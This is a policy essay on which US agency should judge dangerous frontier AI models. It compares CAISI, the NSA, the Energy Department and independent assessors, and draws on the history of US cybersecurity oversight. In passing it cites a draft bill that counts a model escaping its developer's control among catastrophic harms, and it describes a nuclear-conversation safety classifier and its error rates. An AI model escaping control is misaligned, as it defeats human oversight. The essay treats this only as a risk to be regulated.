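In the power-grid case, CAISI+ would report that the model was safe enough. The NSA couldn't overrule that finding, but it could take its objection to the council, and the Director of National Intelligence could give the President the opposite advice, leaving the President to choose. This would greatly improve CAISI's standing, since its tests had little effect on the June decision about Anthropic's models. The public would benefit less, because the council meets in private. The memo provides for annual reports to Congress and a Government Accountability Office review after three years, but these wouldn't necessarily reveal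 a dispute over one model.

Borrowed testers also don't bring all of their agency's evidence. Under the need-to-know rule, CAISI might know that the NSA objected to the model without knowing about the foreign group. A borrowed tester who expects to return to the NSA may also hesitate to side with CAISI. For this design to work, the civilian head needs both borrowed staff and a right to see the evidence behind an objection.

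### A civilian unit inside a security agency

Britain created the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in 2016 from GCHQ's information-security arm and several other government teams. It publishes advice and helps organizations that have suffered cyberattacks. Because the NCSC belongs to GCHQ, its staff can use the agency's intelligence without negotiating for access, and Britain's Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover the NCSC.

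GCHQ has had to settle disputes between its defensive and offensive sides. In 2018 it described how it decides whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep the flaw for spying. The chief executive of the NCSC, GCHQ's defensive arm, chairs the committee that hears contested cases, and can take the hardest ones to GCHQ's director and the foreign secretary. That gives the defensive side real influence, but GCHQ doesn't normally publish individual decisions, so outsiders can't tell how often that side wins.

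An American copy would put a group of AI testers with its own name and website inside the NSA. The proposal from Sean Cairncross's office for an evaluation center under the Director of National Intelligence was similar. In the power-grid case, the analysts could show the testers their evidence the same afternoon, and the testers might well change their minds. If they still disagreed, the NSA Director would decide. The unit could publish its general methods but would be very unlikely to publish its disagreement with the director.

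This design is good at resolving disputes caused by missing information, but bad at exposing disputes caused by different priorities. Britain itself has not used it for AI. UK AISI works with the NCSC but is outside GCHQ.

### A department with both missions

Some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to the Energy Department, the Department of War or the State Department, according to Transformer. Energy has national-security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. War has expertise in military uses, and State has expertise in diplomacy. Moving CAISI to War would simply put a security agency in charge. State could help negotiate testing agreements with other governments, but it would have to bring in nearly all its testers from elsewhere.

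None of these moves is close to happening. The AI Security and Innovation Act, the House bill that would write CAISI into law, provides only for a study of moving it out of NIST and making it a separate office or agency within Commerce. The Great American AI Act, an earlier discussion draft, would have moved CAISI out of NIST but kept it within Commerce.

Energy is the most plausible of the three because it already does both open science and secret weapons work. Its Office of Science funds research published in ordinary journals, and the National Nuclear Security Administration has been a semi-autonomous part of the department since 2000. Energy also has its own intelligence office. If CAISI belonged to the department and disagreed with the weapons laboratories about how much a model helps with nuclear or biological weapons, the Energy Secretary could hear both sides and decide.

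The Energy Department fits the power-grid case less well. It works with electricity companies and knows what an attack could do to them, but the evidence about the foreign group would probably come from the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon. Even if the Secretary of Energy resolved the dispute within the department, the Pentagon could still disagree. The White House would then have to step in, as it would with CAISI+.

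The history of the Atomic Energy Commission is a further reason for caution. The commission made nuclear weapons and both promoted and licensed nuclear power. In 1974 Congress gave the licensing to a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the weapons and research to another, which became part of the Energy Department in 1977. The Energy Department therefore inherited the promotional work. It would have a similar conflict over AI if it judged models from companies whose supercomputers and software it wanted for its own research.

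The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is better evidence for civilian leadership. It uses intelligence to decide what kind of armed attack a nuclear plant must be able to repel. In 2007, after taking comments, it issued a public rule that described the threat in general terms and withheld the details. A civilian regulator can therefore set a standard that depends partly on secrets. However, the 1974 split did not extend the commission's licensing to the weapons plants, and the independent safety board that Congress created for those plants in 1988 can only make recommendations. A similar division for AI could leave the military's own models outside the civilian overseer's authority.

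### Independent assessors

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (9 October 2026) objects that Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA Director both help set the threshold for covered frontier models and apply it, with no outside expert to catch a mistake. The paper proposes putting federally funded research and development centers between the developers and the agencies.

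Universities, nonprofits or companies run these centers under long-term arrangements with a government sponsor. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* counts 42 of them, sponsored by 12 agencies. The October proposal names four candidates, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The candidates already have secure buildings, cleared staff and contracts with the Defense Department. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess.

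The procedure would resemble the government's approval of cloud-computing services, in which an outside assessor examines the service and a federal agency decides whether to authorize it. For AI, the Defense Department would choose the research centers, and cleared agencies would keep the final decision. According to the proposal, the extra step would take time and money, but this would be manageable because the centers already exist.

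In the power-grid case, Lincoln Laboratory might agree with CAISI that the model adds little to what attackers can already do. The NSA Director could still label it a covered frontier model. But he would have to contradict a written assessment by people with access to the same secrets, and Congress could ask for that assessment. This would make a bad decision harder to defend.

The weakness is that a center can be independent of the developers and still depend on the government. The NSA sponsors another of the four candidates, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, so that center would be an awkward choice for checking the NSA's work.

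An earlier plan would avoid that problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a new research center, which CAISI would help supervise. A small version would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The plan compares a larger one to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of $130 million. Recent centers took about 18 months to set up, which is a long time in AI. The plan also notes that sponsors can micromanage their centers, a complaint that arose after the Energy Department tightened its supervision.

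The October proposal also covers the "trusted partners" that get a model early. NIST would consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for choosing them, based on what an organization does. A bank or water company could then see whether it qualified, and would have grounds to complain if the government chose a less suitable rival instead.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, would extend this openness to the models. She points out that officials have long published technical limits in export rules, such as encryption key length, while keeping their assessment methods secret. The government could likewise publish the abilities that trigger a review and keep the test questions classified. But on 13 October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished and that it was unclear even who had access to it.

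Anthropic's draft bill relies on private assessors registered with the Commerce Department, who would review the largest developers and report an imminent danger within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Only Commerce could then act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. It would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. In the power-grid case, the NSA would have to convince Commerce, which would have to convince the judge. This process strongly protects developers, including Anthropic, but it could be too slow if the foreign group were ready to attack.

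Private assessors also need protection from the companies they assess. The Associated Press reports that, under voluntary arrangements, AI companies can limit evaluators' access or stop using them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has nevertheless given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

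### How the foreign-investment committee handles disputes

The United States already has a civilian-led body that uses secret intelligence to judge private business deals. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign purchases of American companies. The Treasury chairs it, and its voting members include Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. The Director of National Intelligence prepares an assessment of the threat, but has no vote and, by law, no other policy role on the committee.

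The committee divides each risk into three parts: the threat from the buyer, the vulnerability of the American business, and the consequences if the buyer exploits it. This division suits the power-grid case well. The intelligence agencies would describe the foreign group, CAISI would measure what the model adds to the group's abilities, and Energy would estimate the damage from an attack. CAISI and the analysts could both be right, because they would be answering different questions. The committee also often approves a purchase on conditions. Its AI equivalent might let the developer release the model on Monday with that one skill blocked, and remove the block once the power companies had repaired their systems.

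If the members can't agree, the case goes to the President, who alone can prohibit a purchase, so a good procedure for combining evidence doesn't keep politics out of the final decision. The committee failed to reach a consensus on Nippon Steel's bid for U.S. Steel in December 2024. President Biden blocked the deal in January 2025, and President Trump allowed it that June, with conditions, after a new review.

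A civilian chair hasn't made the committee very open either. The committee keeps companies' filings confidential and publishes mostly statistics. One improvement came from a lawsuit by Ralls, a Chinese-owned company. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that Ralls had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence against its purchase of some wind farms. AI developers have no comparable right under Executive Order 14409.

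The precedent has two limits. Congress gave the committee and the President legal power over purchases, but most of the government's AI testing is voluntary. The committee's full process can also take more than three months, and companies can usually delay a purchase more easily than an AI developer can hold back a model while its competitors release theirs.

### Objections to heavy review by any agency

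David Sacks, the former White House adviser, is more concerned with how much the government reviews than with who does it. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) quotes him as writing that the June framework should cover only models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not every new version of an existing model. He called the cut from 90 days to 30 a "game changer" because developers could complete the government's review during their own preparations and release on time.

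Sacks has a point about delay, which can also weaken security if it keeps a useful defensive tool from hospitals and banks. His side can also point to nuclear power. American regulators approved no new power reactors for construction between 1978 and 2012, although utilities had also stopped ordering them. But someone has to find out whether a new version is a step-change, and a developer eager to release it would be a poor choice as the only judge. The Congressional Research Service warned that the voluntary framework could miss risks if its criteria were too narrow or the review too short. Sacks's rule would reduce the number of long reviews, but the government would still need a competent agency to choose which models get one.

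Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that letting the government help choose trusted partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The Defense Department had already labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred defense contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued.

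Moving the decision to a civilian agency would not remove this danger, because the President can also fire the Commerce Secretary. Requiring published criteria and a judge's approval would reduce the danger under either kind of agency, but it would also make review slower and more formal. People who share both Sacks's concern and Londoño's therefore face a hard choice, unless they reject government review altogether.

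### Money and legal authority

Others accept the need for oversight but think the agency's place in government matters less than its resources and powers. Transformer makes this argument about CAISI, which it says has the right expertise but lacks "money, authority and influence". Its account of the June controls on Anthropic's models supports the claim, because it describes pressure from officials who did not run a testing agency. Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic to restore access, while Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, pushed for terms friendlier to the industry.

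The comparison with Britain suggests that funding matters in particular. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. Neither body has power over developers, so the difference is probably due in part to UK AISI's larger staff and budget. The comparison isn't conclusive, because CAISI may have reported flaws that the companies didn't publish. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with the $20 million a year in the House bill, CAISI could do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better".

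Security agencies and the Treasury also need money for new duties. Executive Order 14409 relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the software-flaw clearinghouse in fiscal year 2027.

The bills before Congress in December 2026 show how much legal authority can vary within one department. Hashim and colleagues compare three bills that would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both bills would rely on independent organizations to check the models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they would test models even before the developer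 used them internally.

SAFE would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve and require human oversight of the work, which could effectively ban fully automated AI research. Its sponsors promise civil penalties and emergency powers, and describe the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A developer would notice the difference between SAFE and FRONTIER much more than CAISI's move from Commerce to Energy with its present powers.

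That is a good argument for settling powers and budgets first, but it weakens as the overseer's powers grow. An overseer that can only give advice does limited harm if it is secretive or biased. If an overseer can hold back a product or slow a company's research, the company and its competitors need to be able to challenge it, which would be easier at Commerce than at the NSA. The choice of agency also affects the overseer's budget, as the administration's cuts to CISA and its gentler treatment of the NSA suggest.

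SAFE's timetable would make cooperation between agencies urgent even with a civilian agency in charge. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. Until then, Commerce could halt a model but would lack most of the new testing system, so it would probably have to rely heavily on the NSA and the Energy Department for evidence.

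## The earlier contest between the NSA and civilian agencies over cybersecurity

In the 1980s the NSA and the standards agency that is now NIST, CAISI's parent, competed to set the rules for protecting the government's unclassified computers. Homeland Security later joined, and parts of the contest continue today. It is the closest American precedent for the argument over frontier AI, and both sides can find support in it.

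### The 1984 directive

On 17 September 1984 President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145). Computers and telephone networks were merging, which gave foreign spies new ways to get information. Officials also worried that a spy could work out secrets by collecting enough unclassified information. The White House directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), therefore covered systems holding "sensitive, but unclassified" information as well as classified systems.

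The directive made the NSA Director the "National Manager" for the security of all these systems. He could look for weaknesses in government computers, but had to warn an agency's head before monitoring that agency's communications. He approved all security standards and equipment, ran a center for certifying systems, and reviewed agencies' security budgets each year. The Commerce Secretary could issue computer security standards only if a steering group of senior officials approved them, and Commerce had no seat in that group. Commerce had a vote on the committee below the steering group, where 12 of the 22 voting members came from defense or intelligence agencies.

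The NSA now had both the formal lead and most of the expertise. An assistant to the NSA Director wrote in an internal memo that the agency had "engineered" the directive, according to *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a history by EPIC, a privacy group that opposed the NSA's role.

The NSA had a reasonable case, because civilian agencies were protecting their computers badly. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed 25 systems at 17 civilian agencies and found all of them vulnerable. Only two had adequate training. GAO's testimony to Congress, *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), called the directive a positive step toward a policy framework but warned that agencies might not know whose rules to follow.

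A follow-up policy in October 1986 did more to turn people against the arrangement. In it, National Security Adviser John Poindexter extended the "sensitive" label to a wide range of economic, financial, industrial and agricultural information. Raymond Kammer, deputy director of the National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, told Congress that the definition covered any data worth spending money on. Companies that sold access to databases feared that the NSA would restrict their products. Poindexter's successor, Frank Carlucci, withdrew the policy in March 1987 after negotiating with House committees, but NSDD-145 remained in force.

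### What the Computer Security Act changed

The NSA opposed an earlier version of the Computer Security Act in 1986, according to the CIA's *Update on Computer Security Legislation*. In February 1987 its Director, William Odom, told the House that the new version would give the standards agency work the NSA was already doing. In its report on the bill, *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology acknowledged the risk of duplication but concluded that civilian agencies needed a civilian authority. Reagan signed the bill on 8 January 1988.

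The U.S. Congress's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988) divided responsibility for federal computer security by type of system. The NSA kept classified, intelligence and weapons systems, while the standards agency was to write security standards for other federal systems holding sensitive information. The Commerce Secretary could make those standards binding. The agency had to draw on the NSA's guidelines only to the extent it found them suitable. The President could overrule a standard, but had to do so personally, notify two congressional committees and publish the decision.

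Under the 1987 Act, then, the NSA advised and a civilian agency decided. Executive Order 14409 reverses this relationship.

Congress did much less about the standards agency's lack of expertise. Kammer supported the bill but told the committee that the NSA had technical skills his agency lacked and was unlikely to acquire. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the new duties would cost the agency $4 million to $5 million a year, assuming it had help from the Defense Department's computer security center, which the NSA ran. That is roughly $11 million to $14 million in 2026 prices, or about what CAISI gets now.

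NIST's dependence on the NSA was evident within 15 months. In March 1989 Kammer, by then NIST's acting director, and the NSA Director signed a memorandum on how their agencies would work together. Three people from each agency would review proposed security techniques before the public saw them. If the agencies couldn't agree within 60 days, either could appeal to the secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and the dispute could then go to the President through the National Security Council. NIST could not act on the matter until the dispute was resolved.

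Kammer defended the memorandum in the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) as a structure for discussing conflicts between national security and civilian needs. Milton Socolar, a senior GAO official, told Congress in *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum* (1989) that it appeared to give the NSA more than the consultative role the Act intended. He said the President might block a standard before Commerce issued it, in which case Congress would not be notified. NIST replied that the review applied only to new research projects. Socolar said the NSA could still hold up a project that NIST wanted.

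The Act worked better against attempts from the White House to change the arrangement. A new White House directive in 1990 gave the NSA Director a similar managerial role, but only for national security systems. NIST (1991) told agencies that this directive and the Act had clarified the division of work. In 1994 the staff of a federal security board proposed giving defense and intelligence agencies more authority over unclassified systems. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, warned that the proposal would conflict with the 1987 Act. Congress left civilian standards with NIST when it rewrote the law in 2002.

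NIST had kept the job but still lacked the staff for it. According to Government Executive's *NIST chided for computer security efforts* (1999), its computer security division had about 50 employees and no senior officials. Willis Ware, who chaired the advisory board created by the 1987 Act, thought NIST should ask Congress for $10 million for the division instead of $1 million. The division's acting chief replied that his staff was larger than it had been for some time. The board was still asking for adequate funding five years later, in *The National Institute for Standards and Technology Computer Security Division* (Information Security and Privacy Advisory Board, 2004).

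### Homeland Security and Beckström's resignation

After Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002, the department gradually took over the daily defense of civilian agencies' networks, while NIST continued to write the standards. Before the department existed, federal cyber-defense programs, including one for civilian agencies, already relied on staff from other agencies or the Defense Department, according to GAO's *Computer Security*, a review of spending from around 2000.

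In January 2008 President Bush started the Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative through a classified directive. It gave Homeland Security the lead in defending civilian networks, but the NSA supplied much of the technology. For example, the third version of Einstein, a system for spotting and blocking attacks on civilian agencies, used NSA methods. The department also got a small National Cyber Security Center to coordinate the government's civilian, military and intelligence cyber centers. Rod Beckström, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur, became its director.

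Beckström resigned after a year. He wrote in his letter of 5 March 2009, quoted by Waterman (2009), that the NSA "effectively controls" Homeland Security's cyber work through staff on loan, the technology it installed, and a plan to move his center to an NSA site at Fort Meade. He considered this a threat to democratic processes. Hunton's *Director of United States National Cybersecurity Center Resigns, Citing Obstacles* also reports his argument that intelligence agencies have a very different culture from people who run and secure networks. Beckström did want the NSA involved. According to eWeek, he acknowledged its critical importance to intelligence but had refused to "subjugate" his center to it.

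The letter gives one side of a bureaucratic fight that its writer had lost. It also suggests that the NSA wasn't the only cause of his trouble. Scientific American's *Federal cyber security revolving door continues as Hathaway departs* reports that he blamed officials in his own department and the White House budget office for leaving the center with five weeks of funding in a year. With so little money, the center would have depended on another organization even if the NSA had no ambitions. According to Space Daily, the department answered that it had a strong relationship with the NSA, which does little to contradict his account.

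Dennis Blair, the Director of National Intelligence, drew the opposite conclusion from the same imbalance. He told the House Intelligence Committee in February 2009 that the NSA should do more to protect civilian networks because it had the talent, although he admitted that many Americans distrusted it.

In September 2010 the secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security signed an agreement to exchange staff. Homeland Security sent a senior official to Fort Meade, along with other staff, including lawyers and specialists in privacy and civil liberties. The NSA and US Cyber Command sent teams to Homeland Security's cyber operations center. The agreement gave neither department new legal authority, and Congress didn't vote on it. Homeland Security still depended on NSA staff, which Beckström had complained about, but its own people inside the agency could now object to what they saw.

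### Which agency would receive companies' data

Between 2012 and 2015, Congress debated which government agencies should receive private companies' information about attacks on their networks. Companies wanted protection from lawsuits before they shared this information, so Congress could influence where they sent it by choosing which channels offered that protection.

The House passed the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act in April 2012 and again a year later. The 2012 version would have protected companies that gave threat information directly to the NSA. President Obama's advisers threatened a veto, objecting that the bill treated domestic cybersecurity as an intelligence activity. A rival Senate bill favored civilian exchanges for sharing threat information. Senator John McCain complained that it neglected the NSA and Cyber Command, which he considered most able to protect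 the country. The Senate bill failed twice in 2012, largely because business groups opposed its security standards for infrastructure. After Edward Snowden disclosed the NSA's mass surveillance in June 2013, it became much harder to defend letting companies give information directly to the agency.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of December 2015 settled the matter in Homeland Security's favor. Companies had to remove certain personal information before sharing data with the government, and they generally had to use the department's portal to get protection when they shared it electronically. The President could approve a second portal, but not at the Defense Department or the NSA. The law didn't keep the data from the NSA, however, because Homeland Security had to pass it on automatically to several other agencies, including the Defense Department, of which the NSA is part.

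The portal has been less useful than its supporters hoped. Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of threat indicators shared through the program fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. The law lapsed on 1 October 2025, and Congress took six weeks to revive it.

### The creation and shrinking of CISA

In November 2018 Congress turned a Homeland Security directorate into CISA. The law gave the agency a clearer mission and a higher rank within the department but little new authority, since Homeland Security could already issue binding security directives to civilian agencies.

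After the government learned in December 2020 that Russian hackers had entered federal networks through software from SolarWinds, Congress let CISA search civilian agencies' networks for intruders without advance notice, and in 2021 it gave the agency an extra $650 million. By the start of 2025 CISA had about 3,400 employees and a budget of about $3 billion, and it regularly published joint warnings with the NSA.

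The second Trump administration then undid much of this growth without repealing the 2018 law. It cut CISA's staff by about a third and, according to the Brennan Center, forced out nearly all the senior career officials. As of June 2026, the agency had not had a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office. CISA kept its legal duties and also got a share of the classified AI benchmark. Horizon notes that the NSA Director still holds the title of "National Manager" that Reagan created, now for classified and military networks.

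| Period | Formal lead for civilian systems | Where most of the government's expertise was | What Congress changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984–87 | NSA Director, under the Secretary of Defense | NSA | Nothing until the 1987 Act |
| 1988–2001 | NIST and the Commerce Secretary, for standards | NSA | Gave NIST the job but few resources |
| 2002–10 | Homeland Security for defense, NIST for standards | NSA | Created Homeland Security; had no vote on the staff exchange |
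| 2012–15 | The same | NSA, with growing civilian teams | Made Homeland Security the main entry point for companies' data |
| 2018–24 | CISA for defense, NIST for standards | NSA and CISA | Created CISA, then expanded its budget and powers |
| 2025–26 | The same | NSA, as CISA shrank | Let the data-sharing law lapse, then revived it |

### Can a law keep a civilian agency in the lead?

The record supports a narrow version of this claim. NIST has written the standards for civilian systems since 1988, under presidents of both parties and despite the 1994 proposal to give defense and intelligence agencies more authority. A president would need Congress to take that job away. CAISI had no such protection, so a single memorandum was enough to cancel the role President Biden had given it.

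But a law can't make an agency use its authority. NIST had final authority in 1989, but it signed an agreement that let the NSA delay its work. The 2018 law also failed to protect CISA's staff. A CAISI statute with a small budget could repeat the mistake of 1987. Even with the $20 million a year in the House bill, CAISI would find it hard to contradict the NSA about a model's hacking capabilities.

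### Does a civilian lead without skilled staff depend on the NSA?

Supporters of security leadership can reasonably ask why the government should put a civilian agency formally in charge if a security agency will do most of the thinking, as the NSA did in 1989 and again in 2009. They can also note that the Department of Homeland Security needed well over a decade to build a strong cyber agency, and the administration weakened it in about a year.

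Still, the civilian agencies were short of skilled staff mainly because successive governments underfunded them. Once Congress funded CISA, the agency hired people and did much of the work itself, so the history doesn't show that civilian agencies are incapable of it. But people who want a civilian agency to lead must win funding for it every year, though they may need to win legal authority only once.

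### Defending networks and judging products

The analogy with AI is weakest in what the agencies oversaw. For most of this period they protected the government's own computers, whereas overseeing frontier AI means judging a private company's product, often before anyone can buy it. The 1987 Act expressly gave no agency new power to control privately owned information, so it offers little guidance on when the government may hold back a model.

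One NSA program resembled AI testing much more closely. From 1983 the agency's computer security center rated commercial computer products against published criteria, known as the Orange Book. It also published the ratings, which shows that a security agency can be open about what it tests for. Companies took part voluntarily. A good rating helped them sell to the government, but they could sell unrated products to anyone else. The evaluations often took years, so a newer version might be on sale by the time they finished. AI developers release new models every few months, so a process that slow would be useless to them.

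Expertise is also distributed differently in AI. In the 1980s the NSA knew more about codes and secure computers than almost any company. Today the companies that build frontier models know the most about them, and the NSA has no comparable advantage in judging misalignment or biological risk. Cybersecurity expertise had already begun to shift toward companies by 2020, when the security company FireEye discovered the SolarWinds break-in before the NSA or CISA did.

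Executive Order 14409 also differs from the 1987 Act in that a mistake would affect AI companies rather than federal agencies. If a NIST standard prevented an agency from doing its work, the Act let the Commerce Secretary waive the standard in writing, with notice to Congress and the public. The order gives an AI company no similar way to contest the NSA Director's decision that its model is covered.

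## Whether judging catastrophic misuse requires classified knowledge

The best reason for letting the NSA Director decide which models are dangerous is that his agency knows things other agencies don't. That knowledge matters more for some kinds of weapons, and some parts of the test, than for others.

A test for misuse has five parts. The threat model describes who might do harm, what they can already do and what is stopping them. The test questions are the tasks testers give the AI model, and the answer key is what they use to grade its answers. The result is how well the model did, and the threshold for concern is the result at which the government would act.

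Testers can keep any of these private without classifying it. They often withhold their questions so that developers can't train a model on them. NIST's new evaluation platform, for example, will grade models on exclusive data, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). Classification goes further by limiting access to cleared people who need to know the material. The table gives the likely answer to whether each part must be classified.

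| Part of the test | Nuclear weapons | Biology and chemistry | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Partly | Partly, for programs now under way | Partly, for attackers now at work |
| Test questions | Those about weapon design | Rarely, though testers may withhold them | Only if they use real, unpublished flaws |
| Answer key | Yes, for weapon design | Rarely | Rarely, since an attack either works or fails |
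| Result | Question by question, yes; overall, probably not | Rarely | Only details of holes in real systems |
| Threshold | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |

Executive Order 14409, as printed in the Federal Register, makes none of these distinctions and simply calls for a "classified benchmarking process".

### Nuclear weapons and restricted data

In most cases, information becomes classified only if an official decides to classify it, and the official can do so only if the government produced, owns or controls it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, by contrast, defines "restricted data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, on the production of materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and on the use of those materials to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. The definition covers information that a private person works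 out without seeing a government document.

The Energy Department's rule, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), narrows this somewhat. Officials presume that new information fitting the definition is restricted until the department's classification director decides. But only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary can classify privately produced information, and they must do so in writing. The department must then announce that it has made such a decision, though it needn't give details.

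In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute, according to Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?*. If an AI model combined published physics into a workable design detail, its answer could likewise be restricted data, even if its developer had never had access to classified information.

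An uncleared tester could write a question about weapon design but might not know whether the model's answer was right. A cleared expert would know, but an Energy Department rule forbids cleared people from confirming the accuracy of suspected restricted data in the open literature, because confirmation can do more damage than the original publication. Likewise, if a weapons laboratory announced that a model had answered a certain design question correctly, anyone with access to the model could ask it that question and trust the answer.

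This is a good reason to classify the answer key and the question-by-question results, but a weaker reason to classify the rest. Under the rule, basic science and general descriptions of how nuclear material is made are presumed to be unclassified. The rule also forbids officials to classify nuclear information in order to hide an error, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. An overall score, or a general description of the abilities that would worry the government, would probably reveal nothing about how to build a weapon.

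### A classifier for nuclear conversations

Despite this barrier, Anthropic has worked with the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

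After a year of such tests, the NNSA and Anthropic began to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations as concerning or harmless. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, the NNSA drew up a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing weapons rather than about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with Anthropic, whose staff turned it into a classifier.

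They then needed conversations to test the classifier on. Anthropic had to protect its users' data and the NNSA had to protect its secrets, so the company used example prompts from the agency to generate artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier, the NNSA checked the labels, and they repeated the cycle to make it more precise.

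The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of all its labels were correct. These figures imply that about 73% of the 300 prompts were concerning and roughly 80 were harmless, which is a small sample for estimating the rate of false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless conversations would still make no mistakes on 80 of them about one time in eleven. Real users' conversations about nuclear subjects are probably harmless far more often than the test prompts were, so even a low error rate could produce more false alarms than correct flags.

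In use, the classifier flagged some harmless conversations, including some about news from the Middle East. A second system that reviews several flagged conversations together identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately concerning prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know the company had installed it.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, considers the project security theater. The AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan* reports her argument that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. Phillips's design suggests that public information can be more useful than she allows. But building a weapon is much harder than designing one on paper, mainly because the nuclear material is so hard to get. The year of classified tests might show how much Claude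 could add to public information, but Anthropic's account doesn't give the results.

The project shows that an agency can sometimes turn secret knowledge into something it can share. It involved the Energy Department rather than the NSA. Energy has authority over restricted data throughout the government, and only Energy can initially decide that information belongs in that category. The need for secret nuclear knowledge is therefore a reason to involve Energy's experts, but not by itself a reason for the NSA to lead.

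### Biology and chemistry

Biology has no equivalent of restricted data. The government can classify what its own laboratories and contractors learn, but generally not what a university or company discovers independently. Most knowledge about dangerous pathogens and toxic chemicals comes from medicine, farming and industry, and much of it is in journals and textbooks.

Outside groups have therefore been able to write the test questions and the answer keys. In April 2025 SecureBio, a nonprofit, and several partners announced the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical problems in laboratory work. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3, then a leading model, scored about 44%. The group didn't put the full set online, but writing and grading the questions did not require classified information.

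AI companies also withhold material. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, is a redacted version of an internal document. Following its own policy rather than the government's classification system, the company removed proprietary information, unfinished analyses and details that could help attackers.

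Intelligence is more useful for the threat model. A good test focuses on the steps where people trying to make weapons have failed, and the best evidence about those steps comes from actual programs. Much of the evidence about past programs is public. Richard Danzig and colleagues (2011) interviewed imprisoned members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had money and trained scientists, but it had much more trouble with biological weapons than with chemical ones. Defectors have described the Soviet biological program, and United Nations inspectors published reports on Iraq's.

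Information about weapons programs now under way is more likely to be classified. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign laboratory keeps failing at one stage of production, or that a terrorist group has recruited a chemist but nobody who can work with microbes. Testers with that information would know which step to examine most closely. Governments also run secret experiments. Around 2000, the Pentagon built a small plant from commercially available equipment to learn whether terrorists could produce biological weapons undetected. Such an experiment can reveal unpublished details about how hard it is to make a weapon.

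But a secret threat model can also be badly wrong. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies said the country had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. They relied heavily on an informant known as Curveball, who had invented his story. Scientists outside the government couldn't question his evidence before the war because they couldn't see it. Classified intelligence can help overseers choose what to test for, but it doesn't replace public knowledge of what is biologically possible.

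### Cyber: what UK AISI measured in the open

Grading a hacking test is comparatively easy. The testers plant a piece of data in a protected computer and see whether the model retrieves it.

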